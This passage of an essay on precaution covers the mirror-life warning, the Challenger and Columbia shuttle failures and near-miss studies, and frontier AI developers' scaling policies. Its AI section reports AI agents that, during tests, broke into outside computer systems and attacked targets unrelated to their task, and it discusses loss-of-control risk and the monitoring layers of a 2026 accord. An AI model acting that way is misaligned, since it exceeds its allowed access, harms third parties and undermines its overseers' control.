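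A growing group of scientists then tried to refute the idea that mirror life would be catastrophic. Kate Adamala, who had shared one of the 2019 grants, became convinced of the danger during this work. So did Glass, who had spent much of 20 years trying to build synthetic cells. The scientists learned of the danger by combining what chemists, immunologists and ecologists already knew separately. Nobody had made a mirror bacterium, and there had been no accident.

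In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues published their warning, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They reason that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might fail to fight off a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check also depend on molecular shape. A mirror bacterium could therefore infect many species and persist in the environment as a constant source of new infections. They could not rule out that it would kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

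Adamala and her co-authors do not expect safeguards to make mirror bacteria safe. Biologists could make a mirror bacterium depend on something found only in a laboratory, but it might evolve to lose this dependence, or someone could deliberately remove it. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but not whole ecosystems. The foreseeable benefits are small compared with the risks, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. They conclude that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

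The warning about mirror life could be an information hazard, since it drew attention to a possible weapon. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes the geneticist George Church, who co-wrote the warning, as saying that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. But no one can yet make a mirror organism, and the technical report predicted that well-meaning research would eventually lead to one if nobody warned against it. Warning early therefore seems wiser here than it would be for a pathogen that a skilled person could make now.

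### Objections to the warning

Some scientists think the alarm is premature. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks present science is far from being able to make mirror organisms. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025), he asks colleagues to keep that distant prospect separate from useful research on mirror molecules. The technical report itself estimated that building a mirror organism within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion.

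If mirror life is so remote, however, a ban on creating it gives up almost nothing today. Its remoteness is a better argument against restricting the earlier steps, which have other uses. Mirror life may also be getting closer. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times article also cites Dario Amodei's warning that more powerful AI could shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium.

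Other critics doubt the danger. The chemist David Perrin felt the *Science* article gave readers an inflated view of it, although he found the technical report more measured, according to AAI (2025). Some point out that certain sugars on the surface of ordinary pathogens already come in both mirror-image forms, and immune systems can recognise both. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, puts mirror life at about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity, but he wants more research.

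These doubts lower the estimated probability of catastrophe but do little to change the decision. By the earlier threshold, if the possible loss is a million times the benefit, creating a mirror bacterium is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is below about one in a million. None of the objections comes close to establishing that the chance is that low. Anyone can use this reasoning to justify a ban by imagining a large enough disaster, but it is more convincing for mirror life than for most speculative dangers because the danger has a detailed biological mechanism and giving up the bacterium sacrifices very little.

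Researchers would also struggle to discover that the warning was a false alarm. With recombinant DNA, biologists could feed altered bacteria to mice and see whether they became infected. To run a similar test on a mirror bacterium, someone would first have to make one. Experiments on how immune systems respond to harmless mirror molecules could reduce the uncertainty, and Adamala and her colleagues encourage them. But these experiments cannot show how a whole organism would behave in the wild, so the restrictions may last even if mirror life is fairly safe, because nobody can prove that it is.

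### Meetings, statements and the missing law

In February 2025, at a meeting at Asilomar fifty years after the one there on recombinant DNA, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a call not to create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two people who co-wrote the *Science* article said in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. Meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and Singapore.

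Official bodies have mostly offered advice. A roundtable behind the UK government's *Mirror life* (2025) recommended preventing the development of mirror organisms that can replicate. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* proposed a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can make such an organism. Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have said they will not pay for research leading to one. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

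The firmest rule so far is in the American policy of July 2026, whose funding ban covers creating mirror organisms. No binding international agreement specifically prohibits creating them. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members from developing them as weapons but allows research for peaceful purposes.

Scientists also disagree about which earlier steps to forbid. Adamala would draw the line at mirror versions of ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, because she thinks getting from there to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might produce medicines more efficiently than chemists can. Like Zhu, "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life," the paper in *Science*, supports continued work on individual mirror molecules.

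### Why early closure was possible

Mirror life is not yet feasible, so strictly speaking no option has closed. Scientists instead gave up trying to make it feasible. This is a more ambitious kind of restraint than the ratchet claim describes, and it avoids a difficulty in flu research, where a ban on enhancing influenza has to restrain people who already know how to do it.

Mirror life was also unusually easy to give up. Only a few laboratories aimed to create it, and their leaders knew one another. The benefits were distant, and other methods could provide most of them. No company sold a product that depended on mirror bacteria, so nobody had a reason to hire experts to dispute the danger, as the makers of leaded petrol had done. The warning also avoided Collingridge's dilemma because it came at least a decade before the technology, when researchers could still change direction easily.

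Flu researchers had more to lose than the biologists whom Adamala's group asked to give up the hope of creating mirror bacteria. The flu researchers had built careers and specialised laboratories around dangerous viruses, and their critics were asking them to abandon a method that already worked. They could also point to a natural threat that would remain even if they stopped. What each group stood to lose probably explains their different responses better than how well scientists understood the risks, since scientists know far more about influenza than about mirror bacteria.

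These advantages may not last. If mirror ribosomes become a cheap way to make drugs, more laboratories will own the tools, and some companies will have a commercial reason to create mirror organisms. Glass imagines a future drug company promising that its mirror organisms are completely safe because they will be contained. Scientists stopped when they had almost nothing to gain by continuing, so nobody yet knows whether they would hold back if the work were profitable.

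## The space shuttle: how successful flights raised tolerance for a known fault

Engineers knew of a fault in the space shuttle's booster rockets before the shuttle first flew in 1981. Over the next five years they saw it do more and more damage, but every shuttle returned safely, and their managers came to accept the damage as normal. In January 1986 the fault destroyed Challenger and killed its crew of seven. In this case, learning by doing made people less careful, and they permitted a wider range of risks.

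### The booster seals

Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA, the US space agency. Each booster was a stack of steel segments. At each joint, the rim of one segment fitted into a slot in the next, and two rubber O-rings closed the gap. At ignition, rising pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it. The second ring was a backup, and a layer of putty kept hot gas away from both.

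In 1977 Thiokol tested the steel case by filling it with water under high pressure. Its engineers had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but the metal parts bent away from each other and the gap opened. Thiokol doubted that this mattered. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". In 1979 he drafted a memo warning that the second ring could lose contact with the metal altogether. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found no reply to the memo.

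By 1982 further tests had convinced Marshall's managers that the second ring was not a dependable backup. They reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight. Glynn Lunney, who helped approve the waiver, later testified that despite the new classification he had still expected the second ring to work most of the time.

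### How the accepted damage grew

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. Ships recovered the boosters from the sea after nearly every flight, and engineers took them apart. The main discoveries were:

| Launch | What the engineers found | How managers responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 1.3 mm into a first ring | They left it out of the review before the next flight |
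| February 1984 | Gas had eaten into rings in both boosters | They accepted that it might happen again |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed first rings in both boosters, and heat had reached a second ring | They judged the risk acceptable |
| April 1985 | One first ring had lost 4.3 mm and never sealed, and gas had damaged the second | They put a formal constraint on launches, then waived it every time |

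In 1984 managers relied on a calculation that gas could remove at most 2.3 mm of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 2.4 mm missing had still held the pressure, which left a margin of about 5%. The damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the calculated maximum.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained the April damage by pointing to the seal check before launch. Technicians pumped air between the two rings, and at the pressure they had used, the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing. Later checks of that type of joint therefore used twice the pressure. But the air also blew holes in the putty, which focused hot gas into jets aimed at the rubber during launch. As technicians raised the pressure in two steps, the share of flights with damage to the rings near the nozzle rose from 12% to 56%, and then to 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect and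 accepted it to get a more reliable check.

At preflight reviews, officials mostly asked whether the latest damage was within the range they had seen before. Each safe return with worse damage widened that range, so the standard loosened without anyone proposing the change.

Some engineers became alarmed, and in July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his management that a similar failure in one of the joints between segments could cost lives. The next month, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good second seal in these joints was "most critical", but also that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission thought this briefing was detailed enough that the problem should have been repaired before the next launch. In December, Thiokol's Brian Russell wrote to Al McDonald, the company's project director, asking to have the problem closed in the tracking system although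 nobody had solved it. Four days later McDonald put the request to NASA. When the Commission asked Russell why he had proposed it, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall recorded the problem as closed five days before Challenger's last flight. Mulloy said that closing it was a mistake.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected a temperature of about −3°C at launch the next morning. The coldest previous launch, at 12°C (53°F) in January 1985, had left the worst soot between the rings. Thiokol had since tested how well the rubber springs back. At 38°C a ring stayed in contact with the metal as the metal moved away. At 24°C it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 10°C it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

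According to testimony gathered by the Rogers Commission, Thiokol's engineers recommended by telephone that evening that NASA not launch below 12°C. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation, but would not launch against the company's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing reasons for flying. Somebody pointed out that soot had also leaked during a launch at 24°C. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold launch was much worse, but he could not quantify the danger.

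Thiokol's managers then paused the discussion for about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the most senior, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund withdrew the recommendation. He later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night it found itself trying to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. The burden of proof had moved to the people who feared harm, as it had with leaded petrol.

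The engineers had stronger evidence than they realised. In the discussion they compared only the flights on which gas had reached the rings between segments. Those launches took place at temperatures from 12°C to 24°C and showed no clear pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights, which showed that all four launches at 17°C or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 19°C or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 300.

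The senior officials who gave final approval never heard about the argument. Challenger launched with its joints at about −1°C and broke up 73 seconds later.

### How much 24 safe flights could show

NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. If the chance of loss on each flight is p, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)²⁴, which falls to 5% when p is about 11.7%, or roughly one in nine. The record therefore gave reasonable grounds for thinking that the risk was below that level, but not that it was much lower. To support a figure of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

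*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the Commission's report, compared this figure with the working engineers' estimates of about 1 in 100. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures among nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate for a mature design just below 1 in 100, and each shuttle had two such rockets. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, while engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300.

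Safe flights could hardly settle this disagreement. Suppose someone thought the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 and the figure of 1 in 100,000 were equally likely to be right. After 24 safe flights, they should lower the probability of the engineers' figure only from 50% to 44%. After the loss on the 25th, they should raise it to more than 99%.

The damaged rings were further evidence of a fault, but officials treated them as evidence of safety. Before the last flight, they noted that gas had eroded the rings to only a third of the depth at which one failed in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge that cracks a third of the way through a beam under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because its designers did not intend it to crack.

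Each safe return of a damaged ring made it slightly less likely that such damage usually leads to disaster. But gas had reached the rings between segments on only seven flights, and seven survivals are still compatible, at the same 95% level, with a chance of disaster as high as 35% on each such flight. The engineers also did not understand why the damage varied so much, so they had no good reason to expect the next case to resemble the last.

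By the time NASA retired the shuttles in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. That is close to the engineers' estimate. If management's figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million.

### Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers and engineers had mostly followed the rules. They analysed each new kind of damage, agreed on why it was tolerable and signed the required papers. Vaughan had begun her research expecting to find something like managers knowingly risking the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. She called what she found the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from the design because it has not yet caused a disaster, then use it as the starting point for judging the next one.

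The Commission put more weight on poor communication. Top officials did not know, for example, that Marshall had imposed a launch constraint and then waived it six times. But headquarters had received the long briefing of August 1985 and let the flights continue, so better communication might not have been enough. Feynman found the same pattern in the main engines, which a different company built. NASA had at first required sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it would allow in use. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades, it let other blades run for as long as the first cracked ones had, and counted only a broken blade as a failure.

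Vaughan's account fits the years before 1985 better than the last few months before the launch. By then Boisjoly and some of his colleagues no longer considered the damage normal, and production pressure helps explain why they were overruled so quickly. Mason recalled Mulloy objecting that Thiokol's temperature limit might force NASA to wait until April to launch.

### Columbia and the foam

NASA redesigned the joint with a third O-ring, heaters and a metal lip that kept the gap from opening. It resumed shuttle flights in September 1988 and never used the old joint again, which permanently closed off the option of flying with that fault. But NASA went back to treating safe flights as proof of safety in less time than Czech villagers took to start building near the river again after a flood.

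This time the fault was in the insulating foam on the shuttle's large fuel tank. Under the design rules, no debris should hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off on at least 65 of the 79 flights for which it had pictures. Because the orbiters kept landing safely, managers came to regard the damage as a maintenance job between flights. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers ordered a study of the cause but let two more shuttles fly before the study was due.

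The second of these was Columbia. About 82 seconds after its launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam weighing about three quarters of a kilogram struck its left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests, partly because they did not think foam could do serious harm. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. That summer, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 40 centimetres across. NASA had never run such a test in more than twenty years of flights.

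The Board, which consulted Vaughan, concluded that NASA had not corrected the organisational failures behind the Challenger disaster. The shuttle flew 87 times without a loss between the Challenger and Columbia disasters, which made the foam seem harmless. But the same calculation as before gives an upper bound of 3.4% on the risk of loss per flight, which is far too high to ignore a fault that nobody understood.

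NASA could not have grounded the fleet over every known risk. By 2003 it had waived its rules for more than 3,000 critical parts, and nearly all of them worked. Managers can fairly object that the dangerous faults are obvious only in hindsight, but the O-rings and the foam stood out because both kept doing something the design had ruled out, for reasons engineers could not fully explain. Feynman had proposed almost the same test for recognizing a dangerous fault in 1986.

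After Columbia, the new caution did last. When foam came off again on the next flight, in 2005, NASA stopped launches for almost a year. Crews inspected the heat shield in orbit on all 22 flights after the accident.

### Experiments on near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people in general respond to luck in this way, which two disasters at one agency cannot show. Their participants were students and NASA employees and contractors. They defined a near miss as an event in which chance helped prevent a failure.

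In the first study, participants read about a project manager's decisions on a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck, and then rated the manager. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed. Students and NASA personnel both made this mistake.

In the second set of studies, participants operated a simulated vehicle whose wheels could be damaged, and students' pay depended on the result. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone data on the chance of failure, but gave only some participants a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read the paragraph chose the riskier option more often.

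That could have been reasonable if the near misses had taught participants that failure was less likely, but they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of its probability. If managers think the same way, giving them better statistics may not make them more careful.

Later experiments found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios that included a hurricane and a storm approaching an oil rig. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Someone whose house survives a hurricane untouched may ignore the next warning, while a neighbour who saw a tree fall just short of the roof may evacuate.

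Organisations can influence which interpretation people choose. Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, found in three studies that suitable messages made business students and NASA staff judge near misses more critically. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomaly reports from NASA's unmanned flights between 1989 and 2010. Staff recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when the project seemed more important.

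The experiments mostly tested individuals who had just read a short description, whereas the shuttle engineers studied the O-rings for years and argued about them in groups. The experiments make it more plausible that luck reassured NASA's managers, but they cannot show how much that reassurance contributed to the decision to launch.

### Why airlines learned more from accidents

Commercial aviation is the best evidence that near misses can make an industry lastingly more careful. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about how low they could fly. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

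The regulator soon required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and later tightened the rule. In 1976 it also set up a confidential system for pilots and air traffic controllers to report near misses, according to SMS Pro's *Near-Misses Lessons for Aviation Safety Managers*. People who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty. NASA runs the system as a neutral party because it neither operates airlines nor punishes pilots.

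At NASA, the same managers had to keep the shuttle's launch schedule and decide whether a fault was acceptable. When an American airliner crashes, by contrast, an independent federal board must investigate and publish what it finds, and the regulator can ground every aircraft of the same type. Airlines also make millions of flights a year, so even a rare fault soon shows up in the data. The shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year, which made each near miss far more valuable as evidence. A simple count of successes and failures leaves out near misses. As *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* points out, such a count can make a programme with many near misses look more reliable than a healthy one that had a single unusual failure.

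According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that American airlines became safer after accidents, including those of other companies, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. The airlines did not improve after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Dellsperger's *Near Misses* uses the case to show the harm of ignoring warnings. Federal investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times since October 2021, and very close 85 times. The regulator already had the data but closed the helicopter route only after the crash.

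## AI developers' rules for training and releasing models, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not protect them well enough. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Nine months later it delayed its next model and asked Congress to slow its competitors down. Evidence of the dangers grew throughout this period, so it can't alone explain why Anthropic first loosened its rules and then tightened them.

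Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In 2023 no American law set safety conditions for training such models, so training was allowed by default and any restrictions had to come from the companies themselves.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's rules, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic (2026) describes the rules as "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to add stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

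The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg report, explains the two levels that mattered at first. An ASL-2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but unreliably and in no more detail than a web search would. An ASL-3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use such a weapon.

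Anthropic's policy was to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards were about to become inadequate, and to resume only once it had strengthened them. It planned to test its models at least every three months, so that it could detect the risk while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, measured in computing power and adjusted for better training methods. The policy allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe.

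On paper, Anthropic's policy was a good answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because the company chose the evidence that would make it stop while it still had little to lose by stopping. The policy was also better than Robert Kehoe's 1925 promise to withdraw leaded petrol once somebody had shown an actual hazard, because its thresholds depended on what a model could do, so nobody had to be harmed first. But Anthropic, like the makers of leaded petrol, would carry out most of the tests itself, and its board could rewrite the policy.

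### How the policy worked until 2025

Under the policy, Anthropic soon delayed a release by a few days. In February 2025 its safety staff warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people might be able to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to create biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, although competitors were hurrying to release models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

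In May 2025 Anthropic could not establish that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it treated the model as if it had. The new safeguards included classifiers, separate AI programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The policy's supporters had hoped it would lead the company to take precautions like this without waiting for proof of danger.

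Anthropic also loosened parts of the policy. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed and unreliable testing, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). It admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It also admitted that its methods did not let it confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold, so it had no dependable way to confirm the sixfold margin.

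On 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only theft by highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The new version excluded theft by any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic published the change and called it a minor revision, but the timing raises the suspicion that the company changed the standard because it could not meet it, much as NASA waived its rule on backup seals days before a launch.

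Developers made the first of these revisions because they had learned how hard the tests were to run, and they kept the promise to pause. None of the revisions followed from evidence that the models were safer.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The old policy required the company to stop if it could not meet its own safeguards. The new version separated what Anthropic planned to do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the most demanding safeguards into the second group.

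Anthropic explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not prove that the risk was high either. If, for example, 99% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones pass a test, someone who thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as not should raise their estimate of the danger only from 50% to 52% when it passes. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

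The company had also hoped that governments would act once models reached dangerous levels, but it wrote that politicians had focused on competitiveness and economic growth instead. It added that some of the safeguards it had planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

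Competition is more prominent in the policy than in the announcement. The policy argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point to Time magazine. According to Time, the company still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, but a company with several close competitors can easily conclude that it isn't leading.

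In return, Anthropic promised more openness. It would publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it called "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grade its own progress. Every three to six months it would publish a report on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances. In April, version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought it should, as any developer without a policy can.

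The only new technical knowledge was that the tests were ambiguous, and this did not make the models look any safer. A regulator who can no longer argue that a risk is low has raised her estimate of it, so by the threshold rule from decision theory, the restrictions should have become tighter. Anthropic loosened them because of what it had learned about its competitors and about Washington, and because complying was about to become expensive. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company had decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Anthropic wrote openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels.

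### Karnofsky's defence and the charge of broken promises

Holden Karnofsky, a researcher who now works at Anthropic and led the rewrite, had long argued against treating such policies as finished. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (December 2024), he compared if-then commitments to an early version of a software product. He argued that companies should try them, notice the problems and improve them, because thorough research on AI risk could take decades and AI development would continue in the meantime.

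When version 3.0 came out, he defended it in a personal post. He had been pushing for the change for about a year because he thought some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. A company with a fixed list of safeguards has to work on the list, even when its staff know of something that would reduce the risk more. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepted that many people had understood the promise as unconditional, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

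Critics thought this impression was the main problem, because other people had acted on it. In his October 2023 essay *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic urged people who wanted a pause in AI development to support policies like this one. Anyone he persuaded had given up campaigning for a pause in exchange for a restriction that no longer exists. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic and other leading developers also promised governments that they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds.

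Karnofsky is probably right that the written policy allowed the change. But a promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that point approached. Other developers, employees and governments now have less reason to rely on its next promise.

Chris Painter of METR, a Berkeley research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Time he feared that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm. This is close to the normalization of deviance that Diane Vaughan described at NASA.

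### Rules that depend on competitors

Anthropic had hoped that its policy would encourage others to write similar ones, and within months it did. The three main policies differed in what they promised, but each eventually allowed for looser rules if rivals were less careful:

| Developer | First version | What it promised | What it could do if rivals were less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | To pause training if safeguards fell behind | From October 2024, lower the safeguards it required |
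| OpenAI | December 2023 | Not to release models that still posed a "high" risk after safeguards, and to stop developing any that posed a "critical" one | From April 2025, adjust its requirements |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | To test for "critical capability levels" and prepare a response to each | Make its own adoption depend on whether others adopted similar rules |

Under its clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that a rival's release had changed the risk before loosening its own requirements. It would also have to announce the change publicly, judge that loosening them did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

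The case for such clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little if a less careful company offers the same thing. This is convincing for misuse, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one unguarded model, and a second adds little danger. It is much less convincing for loss of control, because each developer's models might escape control separately. If five developers each run an independent 2% risk of this in a year, the chance of at least one escape is 9.6%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 7.8%, which removes nearly all the risk that developer was adding. To justify continuing, a developer has to argue that it also makes its competitors safer, for example by publishing research. Anthropic argues this, but the claim is hard to test.

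These clauses are nearly the opposite of a ratchet. A single careless release can give every other developer a reason to relax its rules, even if nobody has learned that the technology is safer. AI developers have nothing like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions for putting pressure on a rival.

### What changed in the summer of 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic was again discussing a pause, but only a joint one. It wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, should set the rules.

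Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the first of these incidents had forced his company to pause model training. At the end of September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists both events). These decisions followed new evidence much more closely than Anthropic's rewrite in February had.

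On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that, in the most serious of the incidents, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults might take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

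He also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any significant way. Studying their dangers then, he argued, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models, he wrote, offer many useful lessons about what can go wrong. In effect, he was claiming that Gan's two conditions for a later pause hold: safety research becomes much more productive as models improve, and early lessons fade. He may be right, but a company that expects to profit from each new model has a reason to believe the right time to slow down is later.

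His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law made cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes Altman as agreeing that developers need to pace frontier development.

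### The White House accord

The American government's response was a one-page agreement, which Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use
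- an internal team to check that this monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports and make sure that the company fixes problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors, what standards they will apply, or what level of danger would require a company to stop. It therefore closed off no options, although better monitoring might give someone a reason to close one off later.

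The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began to attack outside systems. An internal team would not have helped much if executives had dismissed its warnings too.

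The incidents put the meeting on the president's agenda, but politics determined its outcome. The administration wanted the industry to regulate itself and to stay ahead of other countries, and the companies signed what they could all accept. Most had already promised more in their own policies.

### Anthropic reaches its research threshold

Models cross one of Anthropic's thresholds if they double the rate of AI progress, so that AI advances as far in one year as it did in two between 2018 and 2024. In version 3.1, the company specified that this means progress in what AI can do, not just in how much its researchers get done.

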